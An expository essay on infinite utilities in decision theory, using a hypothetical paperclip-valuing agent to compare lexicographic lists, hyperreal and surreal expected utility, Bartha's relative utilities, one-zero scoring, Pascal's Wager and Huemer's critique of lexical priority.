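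The agent's choices therefore can't show whether a paperclip also contributes to its lesser values, or by how much, though they do show how those values compare with each other.

The zeros above the diagonal prevent the reverse operation, adding a multiple of a later entry to an earlier one. If we added 0.02 times the second entry to the first, the first entries would become 0.902, 0.916 and 0.91, and Act 2 would rank first. Lesser values would then be traded off directly against the paperclip, so the agent would value the paperclip only finitely.

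### Cardinal and ordinal arithmetic

A LessWrong participant said that infinity plus one is just infinity, and concluded that Kind Clippet would act exactly like Clippet. The participant thought the calculation called for cardinal arithmetic, and warned that ordinal addition isn't commutative, so a + b can differ from b + a.

Cardinal numbers measure the sizes of sets. The set of whole numbers has size ℵ₀, and adding one object to it leaves its size unchanged, so ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and Daniel Rubio explain in *Surreal Decisions* that the same is true of all infinite cardinals. When at least one of two positive cardinals is infinite, their sum and their product both equal the larger of the two. Cardinal arithmetic therefore produces all the same ties as literal infinity.

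Ordinal numbers describe positions in a sequence, and ω is the position that comes after 1, 2, 3 and so on. If one more person joins the front of an endless queue, the queue has the same shape as before, so 1 + ω = ω. If the person stands behind the whole queue instead, they have infinitely many people ahead of them, so ω + 1 is greater than ω. An agent that used ordinals would value survival and a paperclip at ω + 1 if it counted survival first, and at ω if it counted the paperclip first.

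Neither system suits expected utility. Both extend the whole numbers and contain no fractions, so 0.9 × ω and 0.9 × ℵ₀ are undefined. They also don't allow general subtraction. *Evaluating the Infinite* also rejects both as ways of comparing infinite values.

The participant was therefore right about ordinals but wrong that cardinals are the alternative, so the conclusion about Kind Clippet doesn't follow. Another participant suggested sorted lists, which was accepted in a later comment. Lists solve the problem because (1, 0) + (0, 1) is (1, 1) in either order, and (1, 1) is greater than (1, 0). Kind Clippet therefore does better when she has her paperclip and mankind survives.

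### Number systems that contain infinite numbers

A theorist can keep a single number for each outcome by using a number system larger than the real numbers. In an ordered field, addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and comparison all follow the familiar rules. The real numbers are an Archimedean field, because adding 1 to itself enough times will exceed any real number. In a non-Archimedean field, some number H is greater than every whole number. Its reciprocal 1/H is infinitesimal, meaning above zero but smaller than every positive real number.

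Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, uses the hyperreal numbers. The usual construction starts from endless sequences of real numbers and treats two sequences as the same number if they agree in enough places. An ultrafilter specifies which sets of places are enough. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … is an infinite hyperreal because its terms eventually exceed any fixed real number and stay above it. Hyperreals obey the same basic laws of arithmetic as the reals, so Herzberg can carry over von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem almost directly. He replaces continuity with infinitesimal continuity. Under this condition, the agent keeps its coffee if the chance of a paperclip is low enough, but that chance may have to be infinitesimal.

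Herzberg wrote that he didn't see how to prove such a theorem for the surreal numbers, another system with infinite numbers. Chen and Rubio later proved one. The mathematician John Conway built each surreal number from two sets of earlier numbers, a left set and a right set. Everything in the left set is smaller than everything in the right set, and the new number falls between them. Two empty sets give 0, and 0 on the left with nothing on the right gives 1. All the whole numbers on the left with nothing on the right give ω, and adding ω on the right gives ω − 1. Unlike the ordinals, the surreals allow fractions and subtraction, so 0.9 × ω is a number and ω − ω is 0. Chen and Rubio's continuity axiom requires only that the agent be indifferent at some surreal probability, which again may be infinitesimal.

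In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, Pedersen and Alexander (2025) use sums of powers of a symbol ε, such as 3ε⁻¹ + 2 + 5ε. The series are formal, so there is no need to substitute a number for ε or check that the sum converges. A series is positive if the coefficient of its lowest power is positive, so ε is infinitesimal and ε⁻¹ is infinite. Their theorem covers any complete set of preferences that is coherent, which roughly means that no finite combination of trades the agent would accept leaves it worse off. Their gambles pay out in real numbers, but the same series can represent an infinite prize.

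Let survival be worth 1 in each system, as before. The acts then have these expected utilities:

| | Paperclip | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperreals | H | 0.90H + 0.10 | 0.90H + 0.80 | 0.91H |
| Surreals | ω | 0.90ω + 0.10 | 0.90ω + 0.80 | 0.91ω |
| Power series | ε⁻¹ | 0.90ε⁻¹ + 0.10 | 0.90ε⁻¹ + 0.80 | 0.91ε⁻¹ |

With hyperreals, Act 3 beats Act 2 by 0.01H − 0.80, which is positive and infinite because 0.01H is larger than every real number. Act 2 beats Act 1 by 0.70. The same subtraction works in the other two rows. If two acts' chances of a paperclip differ by a real amount, that amount times an infinite number exceeds any finite difference in lesser values. If the chances are equal, the infinite terms cancel and the choice depends on the lesser values.

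The coefficients in the table are the entries of Hausner's lists. A theorist can convert any finite list into a surreal number by multiplying the last entry by 1, the one before it by ω, the one before that by ω², and so on, then adding the results. So if the probabilities are real numbers and the lists are finite, Hausner's three axioms are enough to give an agent a surreal utility function. The extra continuity axioms matter only for an agent that also has preferences about infinitesimal chances.

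Dividing by H also gives a meaning to the LessWrong commenter's proposal to rescale the paperclip's utility from ∞ to 1. The three expected utilities become 0.90 + 0.10/H, 0.90 + 0.80/H and 0.91. The paperclip is now worth 1 and survival is worth 1/H, which is infinitely small but not zero, so Act 2 is still better than Act 1.

### Ratios instead of values

In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, Bartha avoids infinite numbers by defining an outcome's utility only relative to another outcome, with a third as the fallback. An outcome A has infinite utility relative to B, with fallback Z, if the agent likes every gamble between A and Z at least as much as B, however small the chance of A. This definition refers only to preferences, so it doesn't require an explanation of what ∞ is.

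When A is worse than B, the utility of A relative to B is the chance of B at which the agent switches from preferring A for certain to preferring a gamble that gives B or else Z. Bartha's rule is to maximize expected utility relative to the best outcome. In the running example, the best outcome is the paperclip together with mankind's survival, and Z is neither. The best outcome has relative utility 1. The paperclip alone does too, because the agent wouldn't accept even a slight risk of losing a certain paperclip for the chance that mankind also survives. Survival alone has relative utility 0, because the agent would give it up for any chance of the paperclip. The acts therefore have expected relative utilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, so the rule selects Act 3.

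Acts 1 and 2 tie on this measure, which discards information about lesser values. Bartha says that his test identifies acts that are best relative to a particular fallback, and that an act can pass it without being the best overall. The agent still prefers Act 2 to Act 1, since Bartha keeps all the axioms except continuity, including independence. If Act 1 is the fallback, its utility relative to Act 2 is 0 and Act 2's is 1, but this only restates the preference.

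Bartha's approach also reverses the usual order of Pascal's argument. For him, calling salvation infinitely valuable already means that a person would take any chance of it, so its infinite value can't be a separate reason for taking the chance.

In both Bartha's approach and Hausner's lists, the rule of choosing the highest chance of the infinite outcome follows from the agent's preferences, provided that they satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence and that the agent values the paperclip infinitely in this sense. This answers the complaint that the rule is ad hoc.

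### Infinitesimal chances

So far, every probability has been a real number, and the theories give the same results for all three acts. Their results can differ when the chances differ by an infinitesimal amount. Suppose Act 3 raises the chance of a paperclip by only 1/(2ω) over Act 2's. Its surreal expected utility is then (0.90 + 1/(2ω)) × ω = 0.90ω + 0.50, which is less than Act 2's 0.90ω + 0.80. The agent therefore chooses Act 2, giving up a 1/(2ω) chance of the outcome it values infinitely in order to help mankind.

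Chen and Rubio acknowledge that their theory can't describe an agent that refuses to trade even an infinitesimal chance of the paperclip for an ordinary good. Their continuity axiom guarantees that, for any ordinary good, there is some infinitesimal chance of the paperclip that the agent would give up to get it. Herzberg's axiom has the same consequence. Lists can describe an agent that refuses all such trades, because the general version of the theorem by McCarthy and colleagues also covers lotteries with infinitesimal probabilities. The list needs further entries for differences in infinitesimal chances of a paperclip, placed ahead of the lesser values.

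Chen and Rubio use an example to show what an infinitesimal probability might mean. A man named Blaise has a ticket to salvation and won't sell it at any price. After he sees a great deal of evidence that the ticket isn't genuine, he becomes willing to sell it for some finite sum, but still wouldn't give it away. They conclude that he now gives the ticket an infinitesimal chance of being genuine, since an infinitesimal times an infinite number can be finite. The story also fits a simpler explanation, in which Blaise never valued salvation infinitely and only wanted more money than anybody had offered.

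### Two infinite outcomes of different size

Now suppose that the agent values an ordinary paperclip infinitely and likes a gold one even more. It can keep an ordinary paperclip for certain or gamble on a gold one, with nothing if it loses. Its choice depends on how much better gold is:

| Gold compared with ordinary | 10% chance of gold | 60% chance of gold |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely better (ω² against ω) | Gambles | Gambles |
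| Twice as good (2ω against ω) | Keeps the ordinary one | Gambles |
| Better by a finite amount (ω + 1 against ω) | Keeps the ordinary one | Keeps the ordinary one |

Literal infinity can't represent these differences, since ω², 2ω and ω + 1 would all be ∞. Bartha discusses the same choice with two gods, one offering regular salvation and the other a deluxe version. He favours the pattern in the bottom row, which he calls the Parallax Postulate. If an outcome already looks infinitely good from where the agent stands, the agent won't risk losing it for a better one. He compares this to two very distant stars, which look equally fixed from Earth although one is much farther away. He doesn't claim that rationality requires the postulate.

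Bartha presents this flexibility as an advantage over lexicographic lists, but the comparison uses only one such list, which gives the deluxe outcome its own entry ahead of everything else. Other lists can express the rest of the table. If the first entry is the chance of any paperclip and the second gives extra credit for gold, the agent follows the Parallax Postulate. If the first entry counts a gold paperclip twice, the agent treats gold as twice as good. Hausner's theorem guarantees that any agent satisfying his axioms has a list that represents its preferences.

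Chen and Rubio describe a case in which the best choice depends on both the size of an infinite reward and its probability. Someone assigns probability 0.5 to Zeus, who rewards only his own followers, and 0.1 to Apollo, who rewards only atheists. (A third god, who rewards everybody, has probability 0.3.) If the rewards and punishments all have the infinite size ω, following Zeus is best. If Apollo's reward is of a high enough order of infinity, atheism becomes best, although Apollo is much less likely to exist. Following Zeus is best again if the probability of Apollo falls to a small enough infinitesimal. An observer would need to know both the sizes and the probabilities to predict this person's choice.

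### Which infinite number?

Hájek objects that surreal and lexicographic versions of Pascal's Wager make the value of salvation arbitrary. If it is ω, then ω + 1 would be better, and ω² infinitely better. Herzberg replies that the scale of ordinary utilities is also arbitrary, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's preferences.

His reply works only in part. Raising the paperclip's value from H to 2H while survival stays at 1 isn't a change of scale, which would double both values. Herzberg assumes that the agent can compare lotteries with any hyperreal probabilities, and for such an agent H and 2H describe different preferences. With H, it would give up the certainty of mankind's survival for any chance of the paperclip above 1/H, and with 2H for any chance above 1/(2H). Its preferences therefore fix the ratio of the paperclip's value to that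 of survival. But if the agent only ever faces real probabilities, H and 2H lead to identical choices, and nothing about the agent determines which is correct.

Constructing the hyperreals also requires choosing an ultrafilter. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … equals 0 under some ultrafilters and 1 under others. The surreals require no ultrafilter, but they include a copy of every ordered field and so contain far more infinite numbers than any agent's preferences require. Pedersen and Alexander instead use power series, which form the smallest field that contains the agent's scale of values and for which every larger field adds new orders of magnitude. Bartha's relative utilities and Hausner's lists don't require choosing an infinite number, although the units of a list's entries are still conventional.

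Hájek also took Pascal to mean that nothing could be added to salvation to make it better, and he doubted that any theory could satisfy this condition and still rank a higher chance of salvation above a lower one. Herzberg constructs a number system that does both. Its greatest value stays the same when a finite amount is added, but shrinks when multiplied by a probability below 1. In his theorem for this system, however, the agent must be indifferent among all outcomes other than salvation. A paperclip agent of this kind would still choose Act 3, but with no lesser values it would have no reason to prefer Act 2 to Act 1.

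## Does such an agent act like one that scores the outcome 1 and everything else 0?

An agent that wants a paperclip and cares about nothing else is easy to describe without infinite utility. We can model it as a one-zero agent, because such an agent's expected utility for an act is P(X), the probability that the act leads to outcome X.

The LessWrong commenter who proposed rescaling infinite utility to 1 therefore seems to be right about Clippet, who has no lesser values. Kind Clippet is the harder case because it also cares whether mankind survives.

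### Dividing by an infinite number

Let ω be an infinite number in an ordered field such as the surreals, and let L be the expected value of everything the agent cares about apart from X. The expected utility of an act is then

ω × P(X) + L.

Suppose the lesser values are bounded, so that L always lies between −M and M for some real number M. Dividing by ω gives

P(X) + L/ω.

Dividing by ω doesn't change the order of the acts, because ω is positive. L/ω is infinitesimal, since it lies between −M/ω and M/ω. The commenter was right that everything that wasn't infinite becomes "infinitely small" at this step.

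To get the one-zero agent, we also have to replace L/ω with 0. This is called taking the standard part, which is the only real number infinitely close to a given finite hyperreal. The standard parts for Acts 1, 2 and 3 are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, so the one-zero agent ranks Act 3 first and is indifferent between Acts 1 and 2, although mankind does far better under Act 2.

Taking the standard part loses information, so it isn't a form of rescaling. We can undo a division by ω by multiplying by ω, but once both acts score 0.90, we can't tell from the scores which was better for mankind. For lists, the corresponding step is to delete the second entry, which also loses information. The matrix that does this has a 0 on its diagonal, where Hausner's theorem permits only positive numbers.

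Could some cleverer set of real numbers keep the preferences that the one-zero agent loses? No set can do so for every possible lottery. Shakerinava and colleagues cite the general fact that a lexicographically ordered square can't be mapped to a line without disturbing the order. Here is the proof for Kind Clippet:

1. Suppose that a real-valued score ranks all lotteries as she does. For each probability p, compare a lottery that gives a paperclip with probability p while mankind certainly perishes with one that gives the same chance while mankind certainly survives.
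2. She prefers the lottery in which mankind survives, so it has a higher score, and there is a fraction between the two scores.
3. If q is greater than p, even the worse lottery with chance q beats the better lottery with chance p. The pair for q therefore lies entirely above the pair for p, and the two fractions differ.
4. We would need a different fraction for every p between 0 and 1. There are uncountably many such probabilities but only countably many fractions, so the score can't exist.

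The proof uses more lotteries than anyone could offer the agent, so it doesn't settle whether an observer could tell her apart from an agent with finite utilities.

### When the two agents agree

The one-zero agent chooses as the infinite agent does whenever two acts give different chances of X. Suppose act A gives a higher chance of X than act B, and call the difference d. The infinite agent's expected utility for A exceeds its expected utility for B by ωd plus the difference in lesser values. Since ωd is larger than any finite difference, the infinite agent prefers A, and so does the one-zero agent.

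The lesser values don't even need to be bounded, as long as every act has a finite expected lesser value.

Whenever the one-zero agent prefers one act to another, the infinite agent does too. But when two acts give exactly the same chance of X, the one-zero agent is indifferent, while the infinite agent may prefer one of them. If no two available acts give the same chance of X, the agents rank all the acts identically.

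In another LessWrong discussion, someone asked when an agent with infinite utilities is equivalent to one that replaces ∞ with 1, −∞ with −1 and every finite utility with 0. A commenter replied with a list of conditions, which amount to these:

- The utilities belong to an ordered field that extends the real numbers.
- Infinity is a single constant in that field, greater than every real number, and each outcome is worth either a real number or plus or minus that constant.
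- Changing the decision always changes the probability of every outcome, and the changes never exactly cancel out.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The utilities needn't belong to a field, for example, because lists give the same result whenever their first entries differ. Kind Clippet strictly violates the second condition by valuing a paperclip together with mankind's survival at ω + 1, but the result still holds because the extra 1 can be included in L.

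The list also leaves out the proof's assumption that the difference in probability, d, is a real number. If d is infinitesimal, a one-zero agent that notices such small differences still takes the act with the higher chance of a paperclip, but an agent with surreal utilities may not. A theorist could exclude infinitesimal probabilities, as Bartha's theory of relative utilities does. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* objects that infinitesimal probabilities may be no less respectable than infinite utilities.

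These conditions explain why the one-zero table works so well for Pascal's Wager. Hájek writes that for ordering expectations, "swamping is as good as annihilation", meaning that it makes no difference whether salvation outweighs all worldly goods or those goods count for nothing. That is true of the acts he considers, which are wagering for God, wagering against, and mixtures of the two. Two mixtures with the same chance of wagering for God are the same gamble, so lesser values are not needed to rank them. Acts 1 and 2 are different gambles with the same chance of a paperclip, so an agent whose lesser values are swamped can still prefer one to the other, but an agent whose lesser values are annihilated is indifferent.

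A planning problem in the paper by Shakerinava and colleagues has the same structure. An agent moves between states for four steps, and some moves carry a 0.1 probability of an unsafe outcome, which it must avoid above all else. From one starting point, the agent goes left because that route is safer, even though it gives up a high reward on the right. From another, both routes are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward. An agent that scores safety 1 and everything else 0 would also go left from the first starting point, but it would have no preference between the routes from the second.

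### Averaging over an endless future

Hájek also derives a one-zero table by averaging utility over time, which avoids dividing by an infinite number. Suppose salvation gives one unit of utility a year forever. The total is infinite, but the average per year is 1. Someone who isn't saved, and who enjoys 5 units a year for 80 years and nothing afterwards, has a total of 400. Their average over T years is 400/T, which falls towards 0 as T grows. In the limit, salvation therefore scores 1 and every finite life scores 0.

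Eighty years of misery at −5 units a year also average out to 0. A person who maximizes this average is therefore indifferent between the happy life and the miserable one if both give the same chance of salvation. As before, the method removes infinity from the table by discarding the lesser values.

### When outcome X comes in better and worse forms

Everlasting rewards needn't be equally good. Hájek compares a superb cognac with a mediocre cup of coffee, both bottomless and enjoyed forever. The cognac gives 2 units of utility per unit of time and the coffee gives 1, so their averages differ even though both totals are infinite.

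Suppose an agent can have the coffee for certain or take a 60% chance of the cognac, with nothing if it loses. If it maximizes the average, it gambles, because 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 is more than the coffee's 1. If we instead define X as "an endless drink" and score either drink 1, we predict it will take the coffee, because 1 is more than 0.6. This prediction is wrong even though the two options give different chances of X.

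We can repair the scoring without using infinity by giving the cognac 1 and the coffee ½. The mistake is to assume that two scores are enough. An agent that wants to keep a paperclip for as long as possible raises the same problem, because each duration is a different form of the outcome and may need its own score.

Infinities of different sizes make it harder to model the agent as a one-zero agent. Suppose a gold paperclip is worth ω² and an ordinary one ω. The agent will give up a guaranteed ordinary paperclip for a 1% chance of a gold one, whereas an agent that scores any paperclip 1 will keep the ordinary one. Dividing both utilities by ω² makes the gold paperclip worth 1 and the ordinary one 1/ω, which is smaller than every positive real number, so the only real score that fits the ordinary one is 0. We can still use a one-zero agent if we redefine X as having a gold paperclip. The ordinary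 paperclip then becomes a lesser value, and the one-zero agent ignores it even when no gold one is available, although the original agent values it infinitely more than mankind's survival.

The utility ∞ can't be rescaled to 1, because no real number multiplied by ∞ gives 1 and ∞ divided by ∞ is undefined. A theorist can still replace ∞ with 1 and every other utility with 0, but this changes the agent's preferences. The new agent prefers a 91% chance of a paperclip to a 90% chance, whereas the original is indifferent. The new agent is also indifferent among acts with no chance of a paperclip, which the original would rank by their finite utilities. So the commenter's claim is false for ∞, and it is true for ω only under the conditions above.

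### Adding a score of −1

The same method works for an infinitely bad outcome. If being melted down for scrap (outcome Y) is worth −ω, expected utility is ω × (P(X) − P(Y)) + L. Dividing by ω and dropping the infinitesimal L/ω leaves P(X) − P(Y), which is the expected utility of an agent that scores the paperclip 1, being melted down −1 and everything else 0.

The condition that changes in probability never cancel out matters here, as Plans A and B show:

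| | Chance of the paperclip | Chance of being melted down | Total if melting scores −1 | Total if melting scores −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Plan B | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Plan C | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Plans A and B differ in their chances of both X and Y, but with a score of −1 they tie, because the extra 5% chance of a paperclip offsets the extra 5% chance of the furnace. An infinite agent would break the tie using its lesser values, but the three-valued agent can't.

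The agent's choice in the table also depends on how bad the bad outcome is. The agent chooses Plan C if being melted down is exactly as bad as a paperclip is good, and Plan A if it is twice as bad. The agent's preferences between gambles therefore determine the right score for Y. If Y is infinitely worse than X is good, no finite negative score is low enough.

In 1969, the philosopher Richard Swinburne proposed a table of this kind for Pascal's Wager. If God exists, wagering for God scores 1 and wagering against scores −1, and if God doesn't exist, both score 0. In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, Bartha quotes Howard Sobel's objection that Pascal distinguishes among worldly goods, but they would all have to score 0 on a bounded scale with salvation at the top. Bartha accepts that this is true of any single scale. His own table also gives salvation 1 and everything else 0, and he calls it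 a kind of projection onto the highest plateau of a person's preferences. He recovers the differences among worldly goods by calculating further tables in which he measures those goods against each other.

Bartha uses a similar method to break some ties. In one example, the first of two possible gods damns his own followers and saves everyone else, and the second saves only her followers. When damnation is the fallback, following the second god and following neither both score 1 everywhere, because neither option risks damnation. Bartha removes the dominated option of following the first god, replaces damnation with a worldly fallback, and calculates again. Following the second god now ranks above following neither, because it gives an extra chance of salvation. But the procedure wouldn't break the tie between Acts 1 and 2, because the paperclip remains uncertain under both.

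Another of Bartha's examples shows how a coarse score can affect a practical decision. A highwayman is robbing Alex, who regards murder as infinitely bad. Alex can flee or cooperate. A nasty highwayman will murder him gently if he cooperates. If he flees, a nasty highwayman who is fit will murder him brutally, but he will escape one who is flabby. If the highwayman isn't nasty, Alex survives either way. Bartha scores both kinds of murder 0 and every kind of survival 1, and concludes that Alex should flee whatever the probabilities.

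That conclusion depends on treating the two murders as practically equal. Suppose a gentle murder is worth −ω and a brutal one −2ω. If Alex cooperates with a nasty robber, he gets −ω. If he flees, his expected utility is −2ω times the chance that the robber is fit, so he should flee only if he thinks that chance is below 50%. On a scale where escape scores 1 and brutal murder scores 0, gentle murder scores ½. Scoring both murders 0 can therefore lead Alex to the wrong choice, even though both are infinitely worse than a beating.

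### How the one-zero agent behaves

When the conditions hold, both theories predict the same behaviour, and much of it is distinctive. The agent will give up any ordinary good for any increase in its chance of having a paperclip. For example, it will trade its house for a better lock that raises the chance from 90% to 90.01%, provided the house doesn't help it get or keep a paperclip.

The proviso matters because ordinary goods can still be useful as means. Suppose the agent has £100 and can spend all of it on either a lock, which would raise the chance of the outcome from 90% to 91%, or a contract for a replacement paperclip, which would raise it to 95%. The agent buys the contract. It turns down the lock only to save its money for the purchase that helps most, though somebody who saw this might think it was being careful with its money for the usual reasons.

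The agent also keeps guarding the paperclip after it has one. The LessWrong participant who invented Clippet called her a "Paperclip Satisficer", meaning that one paperclip is enough for her, but expected her to go to any lengths to keep it. The formula explains both, because she maximizes the probability of having at least one paperclip and doesn't want more for their own sake.

This is why spares are useful. Suppose each paperclip has a 90% chance of lasting the year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one lasts the year is 90% with one paperclip, 99% with two, and 99.9% with three. Each spare adds a tenth as much as the one before, but the gain never reaches zero, so the agent will always buy another unless spending the money elsewhere would raise that chance more.

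The agent is also cautious with its spare paperclips. Suppose it has two and can swap one for an even chance of ten more. The swap would raise the average number of paperclips it holds from 2 to 6, but lower its chance of having at least one at the end of the year from 99% to about 95%, so it refuses. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would accept.

Only certainty would satisfy the agent, and under regularity it never reaches certainty, because losing a paperclip is always logically possible. It may still stop acting. For example, it leaves the safe alone if opening it to add a lock would expose the paperclip to more danger than the lock would remove. The agent refuses any offer, however generous, that would lower its overall chance of having a paperclip, but it will sell the one it has if the proceeds improve its chance of having one later.

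All of this assumes that X means still having a paperclip, either at some later date or throughout some period. If the agent only wants to have held a paperclip once, X is certain as soon as it picks one up. No later act can change P(X), so a one-zero agent has no further preferences, while Kind Clippet can devote herself entirely to mankind.

An agent that knowingly chooses Act 2 when it could have Act 3 neither values the paperclip infinitely nor scores it 1 and everything else 0. The infinite theory therefore still makes predictions, despite the equivalence. But wherever the chances of X differ, the theory doesn't need infinity, because giving the paperclip a utility of 1 and everything else 0 leads to the same predictions as giving it ω.

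When two acts have the same chance of producing the infinitely valued outcome, the infinite theory can make a prediction that the one-zero theory doesn't. Kind Clippet must choose Act 2 over Act 1, while a one-zero agent may choose either. Seeing an agent knowingly choose Act 1 would therefore be evidence that it isn't Kind Clippet, but not that it isn't a one-zero agent.

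## Would such an agent's lesser values ever affect what it does?

Some participants in the LessWrong thread doubted that Kind Clippet would ever have to choose between two acts with exactly the same chance of producing a paperclip. If they were right, her lesser values would never affect what she does, and no observer could tell her apart from Clippet, who has no lesser values.

The argument that such an agent's lesser values never affect what it does rests on the claim that every act has side effects. Even the smallest act takes time that the agent could have spent guarding or replacing its paperclip. The chances of a paperclip under any two acts will therefore differ, if only very slightly. Since the agent gives absolute priority to that difference, it never consults its lesser values.

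Suppose Kind Clippet is guarding her paperclip and can raise mankind's chance of survival from 10% to 80% by pressing a button. Pressing it takes two seconds, and she can't watch the paperclip while she does it. If an unguarded paperclip has about a 1 in 63,000 chance of vanishing in a year, its chance of vanishing in two seconds is about one in a trillion. She would otherwise have a 0.90 chance of keeping it, so her options are worth:

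- Not pressing: (0.90, 0.10)
- Pressing: (0.8999999999991, 0.80)

She doesn't press the button, because a delay of two seconds is enough to override mankind's survival.

Side effects can also favour mankind. People make paperclips, so their survival might improve her chance of replacing a lost one. If that added two parts in a trillion, she would press the button, but a one-zero agent would too, so her concern for mankind still makes no difference.

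### How rare are exact ties?

Geometrically, every lottery over the four outcomes (paperclip and survival, paperclip alone, survival alone, neither) is a point in a tetrahedron with one outcome at each corner. The lotteries that give a 0.90 chance of a paperclip form a flat slice through the tetrahedron. The slice has area but no volume, so a lottery picked at random from any distribution that spreads smoothly over the tetrahedron has zero probability of landing on it. With n outcomes, lotteries fill a space of n − 1 dimensions. Fixing the chance of outcome X always removes one dimension, so the lotteries that tie at that chance have measure zero.

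Ties are still possible even though they have probability zero, since any single lottery we might pick also had probability zero. The argument also assumes that options are drawn at random from a continuous range, and real options often aren't. Two acts might give the same chance because both leave the paperclip in the same safe, or because somebody designed them that way. An exact tie needs an explanation of this kind, and we can't work out from the geometry how often there is one.

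### Huemer's three problems

Moral philosophers have argued about the same issue, because many moral theories give some considerations absolute priority. Kant held that people must keep their promises whatever the consequences, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that nobody may knowingly punish an innocent person. On the usual reading, John Stuart Mill ranked intellectual pleasures above any quantity of sensory ones. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) argues that all such theories face problems when an act has only some probability of affecting the higher value.

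One of Huemer's examples concerns Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. A donor can give money to an art school, which might produce a masterpiece, or to a charity that will certainly improve many lives that are barely worth living. If Parfit is right and a masterpiece is certain, the donor should choose the school. Huemer considers three views about what the donor should do when a masterpiece isn't certain.

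On the view Huemer calls zero risk tolerance, any chance of a masterpiece outweighs all lesser values. Almost anyone might produce one with enough training and pay, so the view implies that all charitable money should go to art. Applied to promises, it forbids every act, because any of them might break a promise the person has forgotten. Huemer calls such theories absurdly demanding.

Under maximal risk tolerance, the masterpiece takes priority only when it is certain to be produced (p = 1). No donation makes that certain, so the masterpiece's supposedly infinite value would never affect a decision.

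On the remaining view, the masterpiece takes priority only when p is above some threshold t. Huemer now supposes that the donor has $20,000 and that two struggling artists need $10,000 each. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly below t. On this view, either gift alone would be a mistake, because the money would do more good for the poor, but the donor should make both, because the chance that at least one artist produces a masterpiece is above t. For example, if t is 10% and each artist independently has a 9% chance, the chance of at least one masterpiece is about 17%.

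This violates a principle Huemer calls "Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right". Under this principle, if one act is inappropriate whether or not the agent does another, and the other is inappropriate whether or not it does the first, then doing both is inappropriate. Prohibitions with a threshold violate the corresponding principle for permissible acts, because they permit each of two risky acts but forbid the pair. The words "whether or not" exclude cases where one act changes the effects of the other, such as a bomb that goes off only if someone cuts both wires.

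Frank Jackson and Michael Smith had already raised the same dilemma in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to kill several people, and the only way to save them is to kill the skier. They assume that an absolutist would permit this if the skier is threatening the others on purpose and forbid it otherwise, but nobody can be sure of the skier's intentions. If the absolutist permits the killing when the chance that the skier is innocent is below some threshold, Huemer's problem arises with two skiers whose chances of innocence are each just below it. A rescuer may shoot either one, but shooting both raises the chance of killing an innocent person above the threshold. Huemer notes that many absolutists would reject the assumption about intentions, so he relies mainly on the example of criminal trials.

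He also considers ways to defend the threshold. An absolutist could apply it to a person's acts as a whole, so that the second of two risky acts becomes wrong once the person has done the first. But this would rule out almost any criminal justice system. Suppose t is 10% and courts are a thousand times more cautious, convicting only when the chance of innocence is below 0.01%. Over a million convictions close to that limit, they would still punish about 100 innocent people. If each juror counted only their own past risks, two members of the same jury might need different standards of proof.

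Another proposal applies the threshold to the risk that each individual faces. Huemer replies with an example in which a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, and killing a million innocent people. The man has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. With a threshold of 10%, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

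Some absolutists forbid only intentional harm, hoping that people can be certain of their own intentions. Huemer doubts that they can, since a person might have unconscious intentions. He also points out that even someone certain of their intentions might intentionally harm a person who is only probably guilty, so the question about p would still arise.

Huemer prefers to give the higher value a finite weight W, so that a chance p of affecting it has weight p × W. An agent with these values is the same as the agent with a large finite weight.

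His objections apply differently to a theory that only describes an agent. Hausner's lists imply zero risk tolerance, and a description of an agent can be accurate even if the agent is absurdly demanding. The objection that maximal risk tolerance makes the infinite value irrelevant is more serious, because an agent that is never certain of anything would never show that value in its choices. With a threshold, we can predict the agent's choices only if we also know which acts it considers together.

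### Ignoring very small risks

Kind Clippet would press the button if she could ignore a one-in-a-trillion chance. Ignoring such small chances is a popular way to rescue absolutist theories, and Barrington's *Deontological decision theory* (2022) lists eight earlier works that do so. One is *Moral priorities under risk* (2017), in which the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach defends lexical priorities.

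Lee-Stronach accepts that Jackson and Smith's argument works against theories that forbid a kind of act whatever the alternatives are. He thinks most absolutist theories can instead rank the available options. An agent that ranks its options this way can still act when every option is risky, by choosing the least risky one.

In his thesis, *Morality Under Risk* (2018), he applies lists to an official deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. She believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a pedestrian's death, so safety is the first entry in her list. Raising the limit has a 0.1% chance of an outcome with a safety value of −1,000, and keeping it has a 45% chance of one with a value of −2. All other outcomes have a safety value of 0. Expected safety is −1 if she raises the limit and −0.9 if she keeps it, so she has to keep it, although raising it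 would please passengers and almost certainly do no harm.

Lee-Stronach's solution is to ignore any outcome that is too improbable compared with the most likely outcome of the same act. If the cut-off is one hundredth, the official can ignore the 0.1% chance, which is about a thousandth of the 99.9% chance that all goes well. Expected safety becomes 0 for raising the limit and stays at −0.9 for keeping it, so she raises it. But she still decides on safety alone. Passenger satisfaction would matter only if she could ignore the risks of both options.

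The philosopher Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, shows that what a probability cut-off lets an agent ignore depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose an agent may ignore any outcome with a chance below 1 in 5 million. The agent can give a friend with a headache a pill from a pile of 10 million, of which ten are deadly and the rest are painkillers. If "a deadly pill" is one outcome, its chance is 1 in a million, and the agent must take it seriously. If each deadly pill is a separate outcome, each has a chance of 1 in 10 million, and the agent may ignore all ten. If every pill is a separate outcome, the agent may ignore everything that could happen, which leaves no outcomes for calculating an expected utility.

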